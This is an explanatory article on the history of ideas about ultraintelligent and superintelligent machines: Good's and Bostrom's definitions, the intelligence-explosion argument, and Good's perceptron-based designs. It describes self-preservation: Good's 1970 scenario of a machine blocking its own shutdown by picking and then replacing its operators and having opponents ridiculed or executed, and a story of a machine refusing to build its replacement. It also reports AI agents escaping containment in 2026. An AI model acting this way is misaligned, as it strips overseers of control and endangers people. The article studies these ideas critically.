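# Ultraintelligence and superintelligence: how expectations of machine intelligence formed before language models

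## The two terms and the ideas behind them

An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The British statistician I. J. Good defined the term in 1965 and predicted that someone would probably build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. Later writers mostly prefer the word "superintelligence", which covers more than machines, and they have proposed new dates for its arrival. Good and most of these writers formed their expectations before anyone had seen a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they argued from the meaning of the term, theories of the brain, small early programs, the speed of computers, and the opinions of experts.

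The mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine cleverer than people before Good did. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, traces the idea to both men. In 1951 Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and that people should then feel humbled even if they could still switch off the power. Good later defined such a machine and added that it could design better machines than itself.

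Irving John Good (1916–2009) took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and went in 1941 to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. His curriculum vitae (Virginia Tech, 2004) lists him as the main statistician there under Turing and then under two other section heads. He also helped to specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for breaking codes. After the war he lectured at Manchester and then spent eleven years in British signals intelligence. In his spare time there he worked on Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. *In Memoriam* (Virginia Tech, 2009) ranks him among the founders of its modern form. He joined Virginia Tech as a professor in 1967, two years after his paper on ultraintelligence came out, and stayed for the rest of his career. He therefore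 came to the subject as a statistician with some twenty years' experience of electronic computers, though he borrowed heavily from people who studied the brain.

### Good's definition and Bostrom's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, has a shorter definition, which covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually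 all" domains that matter.

The obvious difference is that Good's term applies only to machines, while Bostrom's applies to any intellect. In 1998 he gave a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possible forms. In the book he also considers people selected as embryos for intelligence, and people with computers wired to their brains. A sufficiently enhanced human would therefore be a superintelligence but not an ultraintelligent machine. Today, though, almost everyone who uses the word "superintelligence" has a machine in mind.

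Groups of people are a harder case. Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community in 1998. They do things that no individual can do, he granted, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain: nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he allowed that a collective could qualify in principle. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from the same reading group, summarises the three forms that he distinguishes in the book:

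- a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster;
- a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together;
- a quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as human tasks are beyond other animals.

The post uses the task of finding a fact on the internet to show why greater speed differs from adding more people. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

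Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", which means with one person at a time rather than a group. This matters because teams design modern computers. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine could outclass each of those engineers separately without necessarily outclassing all 400 working together with their tools and records.

The definitions also differ in breadth. Good requires superiority in "all" intellectual activities, while Bostrom requires it in "practically every" field or "virtually all" domains. Suppose a machine outdid everyone at everything except comic verse. On a strict reading, that one exception would make it fail Good's test, but it would still pass both of Bostrom's. The word "all" matters because it guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines. Bostrom's looser wording doesn't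 guarantee this, although a mind with superhuman scientific creativity would presumably be good at engineering too. If Good counted wisdom and social skill as intellectual activities, which his definition does not settle, then every ultraintelligent machine is a superintelligence, but the reverse does not hold.

Neither author attached a number or a test to his definition. "Far", "much" and "greatly" don't specify how large the margin must be. The comparison also shifts a little. Good used the cleverest person as the standard, and Bostrom used the best brains in 1998, but his 2014 wording mentions only "humans". Two careful people could watch the same system and disagree about whether it qualified.

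Neither definition includes an account of how to build what it defines. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and later in the paper he assumed such a machine "for definiteness". But he kept this belief out of the definition and promised no blueprint. Bostrom explicitly leaves open both the implementation and whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The failure of one approach to AI is therefore not evidence against either concept. A definition is also not evidence that anyone can build the thing defined, let alone by a given year, so each forecast needs separate support.

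### Human-level AI and AGI

Human-level AI is a machine that does most intellectual work about as well as people of ordinary competence. This standard is much lower than Good's, which compares the machine with the best mind in every field. Bostrom treats human-level AI as a stage on the way to superintelligence and suspects that progress would not pause there for long.

Surveys define human-level machine intelligence differently. In the book, Bostrom reports a set of expert polls about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He calls this "human-level machine intelligence", while *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses "high-level machine intelligence". In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers using the second name, but with a much more demanding definition, under which unaided machines accomplish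 every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This comes close to superintelligence, except that the machines need not be better by a wide margin. Anyone who compares dates from different surveys therefore has to check which definition the respondents had in mind. Some of the researchers whose interviews Bostrom cites thought the idea of a human level was ill-defined or misleading. They had a point, because mach­ine abilities do not rise evenly. For decades, some programs could beat chess champions while robots had trouble recognising everyday objects.

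Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people handle, while narrow AI is limited to one narrow task. Bostrom illustrates the difference with chess. Programmers reached grandmaster level with a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors, although people had once supposed, perhaps reasonably, that a program would need abstract concepts, flexible plans and maybe a model of its opponent's thinking. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2014 programs were also superhuman at checkers, backgammon and Scrabble, but Bostrom still classed essentially every AI system in use as narrow.

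Many writers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but "general" refers to the breadth of a system's abilities and "human-level" to how well it performs. A system that could attempt nearly any office task, but did most of them like a weak trainee, would be general without being human-level in the sense of the surveys. Deep Blue was far better than nearly all humans, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would have to be general and also perform far above the human level.

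### Machine learning, neural networks and language models

In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, rather than writing out the rules as in ordinary programming. Bostrom describes a sonar system that engineers trained on recorded signals until it could tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts could. Nobody had to work out beforehand which features of the sound mattered.

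That system was an artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted by training. Each unit receives numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from other units or from the input, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The strengths $w_1, \dots, w_n$ usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless. In each round of training, the computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out whether a slightly larger or smaller strength for each connection would have reduced the error, and moves each strength a little in that direction. The usual method for working out these directions is called backpropagation. Its spread in the 1980s made it practical to train networks with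 extra layers of units between input and output, and such networks can learn many rules that a single layer cannot. The units only loosely resemble real nerve cells.

A language model is a system trained to predict text; today's are very large neural networks. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. In training, the computer compares these probabilities with the fragment that actually follows. A common score for each prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that fragment. A probability of one half scores 1, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. Training lowers the average score over enormous amounts of text. (Good used the same formula in his 1965 paper to measure the information in a statement that someone had believed beforehand with probability $p$.) To write, the model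 picks a likely fragment, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on instructions, conversations and problems with checkable answers, which makes it useful as an assistant.

### Observing a capability and inferring one

Observing a capability means giving a working system a task and recording what it does. Inferring a capability means concluding from something else, such as a definition, a theory of how brains work, a comparison of processor speeds or a trend on a graph, that a system has it or that some future system will.

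Bostrom noted in his book that by 2012 programs for the board game Go had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were improving by about one rank a year. He inferred that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade if that pace held. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Bostrom's estimate was a reasonable reading of the trend, but the trend came from older methods, and AlphaGo relied on large neural networks.

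Observed performance can also mislead, as Good recognised early. A chess program might beat a grandmaster simply because it had an opening trap stored in memory, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless without changing the general principles of chess. Evaluators of language models face the same difficulty when a test question may have appeared in the training text. Even when memorisation is ruled out, a result covers only the task tested. Expecting success on other tasks is again an inference, and with chess that inference failed.

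### Timeline

- 1958: The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publishes his account of the perceptron, a trainable neural network. Good spends a few weeks in 1958–59 as a consultant to IBM, partly to evaluate it.
- 1965: Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine appears in print.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicts the technological means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He calls what follows the "singularity", a point beyond which people could no longer foresee events.
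- 1998: Bostrom defines superintelligence and makes a case for its arrival within the first third of the twenty-first century.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2020: The company OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that can take on many new tasks from a few examples in its input.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- 2026: AI agents at OpenAI escape the closed environments meant to contain them and attack outside computer systems. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a bill to halt work on superintelligence until a new federal department can oversee it.

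## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. He developed this argument over more than a decade. In 1951 he imagined a superhuman machine but no chain of successors. He described the chain in a 1958 lecture, and in a 1962 essay he described how people might build the first machine. His 1965 paper contains the wording that later writers quote.

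### From self-programming to an explosion, 1951–1958

In 1965 Good cited three of his own earlier publications to support the argument. In the oldest, a book review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) discussed a volume of lectures on calculating machines by D. R. Hartree. Hartree was open-minded about the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good took thinking to mean handling symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. If future machines could do this, he reasoned, then presumably so could machines designed before 1948, though less conveniently, because the difficulty lay in finding a suitable program. The program would need some randomness, which random numbers in the machine's store could supply. A machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He thought a machine would probably go from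 being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming.

Good stopped there, remarking that such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book. He had already identified programming, a kind of machine design, as the most important ability. But he didn't ask what the machine would do next with that skill, so the review doesn't describe an intelligence explosion.

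Turing went further in the same year. A timeline of early ideas by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as expecting that machines, once they had started to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In the warning about people being humbled that Wilks quotes, he also called the prospect a new danger that could make people anxious. In these passages Turing describes machines overtaking people but not designing their successors.

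The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to that idea in lectures of 1949, which lukeprog also quotes. He argued that an automaton below a "critical size" can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton building others that have more complexity and potential than it does. His subject was complexity rather than intelligence. The lectures were published only in 1966, so Good may not have known them, although he later used similar words. Good and Turing had also talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, so it is hard to say now who took ideas from whom.

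Good first described the explosion in a lecture at an IBM research laboratory on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the brain and the perceptron, and the explosion comes only at the end. He imagined someone designing a good enough machine, at a cost of, say, $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design an even better machine, and at this point an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

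Barrat dates the idea to talks that Good gave in 1962 and connects it with the crises of that decade, but Good's 1958 lecture at IBM came almost four years earlier. The argument there also requires less of the machine than the 1965 version does. The machine only has to be good enough at designing machines, so one that was hopeless at poetry or conversation could still start the process.

Earlier in the lecture, Good described something like a mechanism for self-improvement, though he didn't connect it with the intelligence explosion. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve that procedure. He called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. Improving that method is type II learning, and higher types follow the same pattern. A chess player who memorises a new endgame has learned in the ordinary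 sense, but finding a better way to study endgames is type II learning.

At the end of the lecture, Good said he thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size". If so, the transition from no very good machines to a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He put special value on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

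The claim about usefulness has turned out wrong. Chess programs and language models found many users while they still fell far short of people in other ways. Machines could still reach a threshold at which they begin to design better machines, but many useful machines would already be at work by then. By 1965 Good himself expected a useful middle stage, in which people and machines working in very close partnership would produce the best intellectual work. He recalled M. H. A. Newman's suggestion to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

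### The 1962 essay: lizard, baby, Newton

The IBM lecture doesn't explain how anyone would get a machine that is "good enough". Good tried to explain this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a collection of scientists' speculations that he edited in 1962. He observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then probably cost many times as much, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce the baby Newton, or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

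The evolutionary argument is a weak guide to how much work each stage would take an engineer. It is based on how long natural selection took over each stage, and an engineer may find quite different stages hard. Good mentioned in the same essay that computers could already play draughts, which no lizard can do, so programmers had not needed to match a lizard's abilities first. The argument about the step from baby to Newton is stronger. Newton's brain was built on much the same plan as everyone else's, so a large intellectual difference between people may well correspond to a small physical one. But we can't infer from this what the physical difference is, or whether an engineer would know how to add it.

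In this essay the "explosive" development takes place in science, and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever happened before in any science. Good expected rapid monthly progress in fields such as medicine, perhaps with human scientists playing only a minor role. He thought the machines could also give political and economic advice, and that they would need to because they would have caused overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing efficient robots.

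Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving machines merely "fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs an immense memory but only a little intelligence. Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he put his main hope for an intelligence explosion in specially bred men and women. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editor's note after the essay adds that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the point applies to any field where progress depends on slow or scarce evidence.

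Good wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably" decide to merge. He saw this as a possible route to world government. His technical reason for the merger was that linked machines could act as a single machine, while human committees have to communicate through slow speech. That explains why merging would be efficient, but not why two machines with opposed owners would want to do it.

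### The 1965 argument, step by step

The famous version takes up only a few lines. Good defines the ultraintelligent machine and notes that designing machines is an intellectual activity. It follows, he says, that such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument is easier to assess with the unstated steps put back in:

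1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. This is true by definition.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. This is a matter of classification, and nearly true by definition.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can. This follows from the definition and the classification.
4. It can also design a machine better than itself. This is an empirical claim.
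5. It will do so, and its successors will do the same, quickly and with large enough gains to count as an explosion. This is empirical too.
6. People can build the first ultraintelligent machine at a price that someone will pay. This is also empirical, and without it the process never starts.

Good counts machine design as an intellectual activity, which raises a small difficulty because design also involves experiments, prototypes and waiting for factories. An ultraintelligent designer would presumably need fewer failed prototypes than a human one, but it might still need some.

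The passage moves from "better than people can design" to "better than itself" without a pause. To see what this requires, treat ability as a single number, which is a big simplification. Suppose that a designer of ability $a$ can produce a machine of ability $f(a)$. People with design ability $h$ built the first ultraintelligent machine, so its ability is $u_1 = f(h)$, and by definition $u_1 > h$. Now assume that a more able designer always produces a more able machine. Then

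$$u_2 = f(u_1) > f(h) = u_1$$

so the machine's successor is better than the machine, and repeating the step gives $u_1 < u_2 < u_3$ and so on. This is a decent argument for the first improvement, and it goes some way towards justifying Good's confidence.

It has two weak points. The first is that $h$ has to stand for whoever actually built the machine. If a large team built it, $u_1$ may be less than $h$, making the inequality fail, because Good's definition only requires the machine to beat each member separately. Good's 1962 remark about linked machines suggests that several ultraintelligent machines could solve this by forming their own team, but someone would have to pay for them.

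The other weak point is the assumption that better designers always produce better machines. This seems most plausible when people understand what they are building. In the IBM lecture, Good pointed out that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding intelligence, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to depend on a neural network that learned. If its builders succeeded mainly through a good training method and a lot of hardware, a better designer might still build a better machine, but it is unclear how much better.

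Even if every machine is better than the last, the improvements need not add up to an explosion. Suppose the first machine has ability 2 and the later gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none reaches 3. Each generation could also take a week or thirty years. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion is therefore too strong. His definition implies only that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could design alone. Anything beyond that depends on facts about engineering.

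Good also mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. This removes the motive for refusing, as long as the machine regards the improved version as itself.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a similar prediction in 1966, but in his version a "rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Such programs need not be better than people at anything when they start, so Minsky's version doesn't require building an ultraintelligent machine first. It assumes instead that a modest program's improvements lead to more improvements and don't soon run out. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine*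 reprints, Minsky calls it "unreasonable" to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He admits that it is hard to say how close the threshold is.

### Bowden's objection and the doubled price

B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because it is easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good took this as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

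Good's estimate of the cost is the most important empirical claim in the paper, because it closes the gap between human-level AI and the ultraintelligent machine he defines. Suppose a human-level machine costs $C$. Bowden's objection is that raising and educating a person costs less. Good says that $2C$ would buy a machine that no number of ordinary people could replace. If the real price were $1{,}000C$, Bowden's objection would apply to every machine anyone could afford, and the intelligence explosion would be delayed.

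Good gives no calculation for the factor of two in his reply. The closest he comes to an argument is in the 1962 essay, where going from a baby to a baby Newton costs only a small percentage more. A note to that essay suggests why people are not cleverer. Nerve cells may already be as small as they can be without making their signals too noisy. A larger head might make people top-heavy, and a taller body might strain the bones too much. If Good was right, anatomy limited human intelligence, and a machine without a human body could keep growing.

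In the same note, Good also gives a reason for doubt. A brain with more than a certain number of nerve cells might have insurmountable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. Good preferred the anatomical explanation but had no experiment to decide between the two. His 1965 paper cites an estimate that whales have about three times as many nerve cells as people, and he jokes that some whales may be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, extra nerve cells alone aren't enough for ultraintelligence, and the second half of the money would have to go on something that nobody had yet identified.

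Bowden's objection assumes that each machine has to be built separately, as each person has to be raised. Good did not point out this weakness in his reply. Once a machine's abilities depend on a program, or on connection strengths that another machine can load, nobody needs to develop or train them again. Even a human-level machine might then be well worth building.

### What an ultraintelligent machine would be worth

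Good also tried to work out how much it would be reasonable to spend. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good used this as a unit, the keynes. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, he wrote, "although the sign is uncertain". Since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested a value of a megakeynes, or a million keynes. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, to build it. In pounds:

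- value of the machine: $10^6 \times £10^{11} = £10^{17}$
- money available: $10^{-3} \times £10^{11} = £10^8$, or £100 million

If $p$ is the chance that the money produces the machine, the project breaks even when the expected value equals the cost:

$$p \times £10^{17} = £10^8, \qquad p = 10^{-9}$$

One chance in a billion would be enough for the expected value to equal the cost. The online transcript of the paper has a damaged figure here, "108" with a note to check the superscript. It may stand for $10^{-8}$, which would make the expected value ten times the cost.

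Good estimated that simulating every nerve cell in a brain would cost much more, a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial cell. At the exchange rate then, $2.80 to the pound, that is about a third of a keynes, so the project would break even with roughly a one in three million chance of success. On his figures, almost any serious attempt is therefore worth funding. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the megakeynes, which is a guess, and with a large enough guess the same method would justify spending the money on a project with almost no chance of working.

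The remark about the sign is a bigger problem for the argument than the size of the guess. Suppose the machine, once built, does £$10^{17}$ of good with probability $g$ and an equal amount of harm otherwise. Its expected value is then $(2g - 1) \times £10^{17}$. If $g$ is 0.51, the break-even chance of success rises from one in a billion to only one in twenty million. If $g$ is one half, the expected value is zero, and no chance of success justifies spending anything. Below one half, a higher chance of success makes the project worse. The case for building the machine therefore depends on whether people can keep it working for their benefit.

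### Control, and Good's change of mind

The proviso in the 1965 passage is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had any method of controlling it, so it must already be docile when they ask. A docile machine could help people control later ones, but the proviso leaves open how to make the first one docile. Barrat points out that writers who quote the passage often leave the proviso out. Good himself omits it in the conclusions of the same paper, where he predicts that the machine will be the last invention that man need make.

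Good returned to the problem in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which calls for an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

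The 1970 paper also discusses switching off the power, which Turing had mentioned in 1951. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Good explains how a machine could prevent this. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. In this scenario the machine only needs to give advice that people follow, which is what Good had wanted the oracles of 1962 to do.

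Good was oddly calm about the worst outcome. If machines replaced people and could not be conscious, the result would be a "zombie world", whose utility he put at zero. He preferred that to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he thought their utility was negative. By this measure, the only loss from extinction is the good that the human future would have contained. That loss could still be large, since he had based the megakeynes on the chance of surviving indefinitely.

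In 1982, according to lukeprog, building an ethical machine seemed to require answers to questions that philosophers had not settled, and Good wrote that one possible approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. This has the same problem as his earlier docility proviso, because people would need to trust the machine's answers.

By 1998 Good had become much more pessimistic. After his death, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written for an IEEE Computer Society award, though nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony. In the note, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought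 international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

The evidence is a short passage that Barrat printed, and "suspects" is a cautious word. Good did not withdraw the claim that machines would design better machines. If anything he sounds surer of it, since he now expected them to take over. His estimate of the result did change. He had already named extermination as a possibility in 1958, but in 1962 he expected rival American and Russian machines to make peace by joining together, and in 1970 he was still proposing "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he thought rivalry between countries would determine the result before such cooperation could.

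## The learning machine Good had in mind

Most of Good's 1965 paper is about how the machine that would start an intelligence explosion could learn, recall facts and use language. Good took his main ideas from the psychologist Donald Hebb and Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, and added a good deal of his own statistics. The design is sketchy, but it shows which problems he thought were hard.

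In his 1958 lecture, Good described two ways to build an intelligent machine. Engineers could copy the physiology of the brain to some extent, or analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing chess, and write a program to do it. Most researchers had chosen the second approach. Good supported both and guessed that an efficient machine would eventually combine them. An ordinary computer would do the kinds of thinking people had fully analysed, and a partly random network would do the rest. He thought this division would roughly match the one between the conscious and unconscious mind.

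### The perceptron

Good introduced the perceptron by imagining a newborn baby who sees a large number of squares and circles. He asked whether the baby would form the two concepts unaided, and whether it would do so if someone rewarded correct responses. A programmer could define a square exactly and write a program to recognise one, but Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn to separate classes without such a program, even if its builders did not understand the classes.

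The machine has three kinds of unit:

- Sensory units, or S-units, form a grid that stands in for the retina. Each is on or off.
- Association units, or A-units, each receive signals from several S-units through random connections. Some connections excite the A-unit and others inhibit it.
- Response units, or R-units, give the machine's answer. Each is on or off.

Suppose that $x$ of the S-units that excite a particular A-unit are on, along with $y$ of those that inhibit it. The A-unit's output is then

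$$(x - y)v$$

where $v$ is a number called the unit's value. (A real nerve cell is more like a switch, which fires only if $x - y$ reaches some threshold.) In the simplest perceptron, each A-unit sends its output to one of two response units, say $R_1$ for squares and $R_2$ for circles. When the experimenter shows the machine a square, $R_1$ sends back a reinforcement signal, which raises the value of the active A-units that feed it. An A-unit with five exciting inputs, two inhibiting inputs and a value of 1 has an output of 3. If reinforcement raises its value to 1.2, the same picture will produce 3.6 next time, and so a stronger push towards "square". Another square that covers much of the same area will switch on many of the same A-units and benefit too.

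Rosenblatt had tried to prove theorems of "statistical separability", the tendency of certain perceptrons to move towards states in which they usefully separate classes of stimuli. Good quoted none of these theorems, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn them all. At a symposium a few weeks earlier, Rosenblatt had apparently said that his new mathematics replaced the old and was also incorrect. Good heard this partly second-hand, from J. W. Backus and W. G. Bouricius.

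That left the experiments, which nobody had reported properly as far as Good knew. A perceptron seemed able to tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of the grid, and there was "a rumour" that it could distinguish squares from circles. Good thought the rumour could be true, because after enough examples any new square would cover nearly the same area as some earlier one. But a machine that succeeds this way has something closer to a large collection of remembered squares than to the concept of a square.

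Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions is rather barbed, beginning with the choice of a good name and the publicity that helped to bring in a $100,000 grant. But he approved of the attempt to prove theorems, since without them researchers might need an enormous number of simulations. The experimental support for learning networks in 1958 consisted of one easy task and a rumour, so Good's later confidence in them must have come mostly from the example of the brain.

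### Cell assemblies and subassemblies

Hebb proposed in 1949 that a concept corresponds to activity in a large group of nerve cells, which he called a cell assembly. In Good's version, an assembly stays active for about half a second while signals circulate inside it. During that time, it inhibits the rest of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) enough to stop any other assembly from becoming very active. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. At half a second each, a sentence that takes ten seconds to say would use about twenty assemblies in a row.

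It might seem simpler to give each word its own artificial nerve cell. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the builders would need about 900 million connections to link every word to every other in both directions, and nearly all of this equipment would be idle at any moment. Good preferred to spread each word over many cells and let each cell take part in many words. To guess how many cells a word should have, he borrowed a method for filing documents on punched cards. Each index term gets $v$ holes, chosen at random from the $N$ positions on the card, and the card for a document with $m$ index terms has the holes for all of them. The greatest variety of cards is possible when about half the positions have holes, which means that

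$$\left(1 - \frac{v}{N}\right)^m = \frac{1}{2}$$

Good took $m = 20$ because "twenty questions" is a reasonably fair game. This gives $v/N \approx 0.034$, so a word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, or around 170 million of the five billion cells he assumed it contained. He admitted that the estimate was not much better than a guess.

Good's main addition to Hebb's theory was the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of cells within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Two assemblies are associated largely because they share subassemblies. If the words "bus" and "fare" share some, then hearing "bus" leaves part of the assembly for "fare" active, so that assembly needs less stimulation to fire. The next thought therefore depends on what the senses are receiving, on the assembly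 that has just been active and on the subassemblies still active from several earlier ones.

Good tested the idea against the ability of some people, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken, to recite hundreds of digits of π. Suppose that Aitken has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit 5 is followed by 9 at one point in π and by 3 at another, so the latest digit alone doesn't determine the next one. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six digits are always enough. The run 415926, for example, is followed by 5. Subassemblies that die out at different times would show which digits had come up recently and how long ago. The theory also implies that Aitken would lose his place if he recited too slowly, and Good pointed out that the slowest workable speed would give some information about how long subassemblies last. This is one of the few places where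 he suggests a measurement that someone could have made.

The theory had a serious problem with runaway activity. P. M. Milner, a student of Hebb's, had noticed that if cells could only excite one another, assemblies would spread until one filled the whole cortex. Milner proposed that cells also inhibit their neighbours. Good added a central controller, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. The controller inhibits the inactive parts of the cortex more strongly as the cortex becomes busier, which would keep the assemblies roughly the same size. But Good had no proof that such a network could hold a very large number of distinct assemblies, and he said the theory needed that proof.

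Good wanted the machine to be a network in which millions of units work at the same time. He suggested giving the units tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers instead of wiring them all together. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

### Training the machine like a child

Each connection would have one of a small set of strength levels. Good proposed that a connection should have a small chance of moving up a level when it helps to fire or inhibit a unit, and a small chance of moving down when it has gone unused for some time. If the strength changed at every use, the machine would change too quickly to be useful, and too many connections would eventually reach full strength. Learning is still reliable with small chances because there are so many connections. If ten million connections take part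 in a thought and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, about 10,000 will change.

This rule strengthens whatever the network has just done, so someone has to tell the machine which actions were right. Good relied on reward and punishment for this. He had no way to work out which of the millions of connections had caused a mistake, something backpropagation later made possible.

In 1962 Good wrote that the machine would be trained much like a baby, first through demonstrations and reinforcement, then through conversation and reinforcement. By 1965 he also wanted it to be something of a robot, with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a human teacher would find such a machine easier to work with. The teacher, like a parent, would not need a theory of meaning.

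Turing had suggested much the same in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test for machine thinking. He proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He saw that rewards and punishments could only be part of this education, because a pupil taught by them alone can learn no more than they convey. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well. Good's plan to move on to conversation deals with the same problem.

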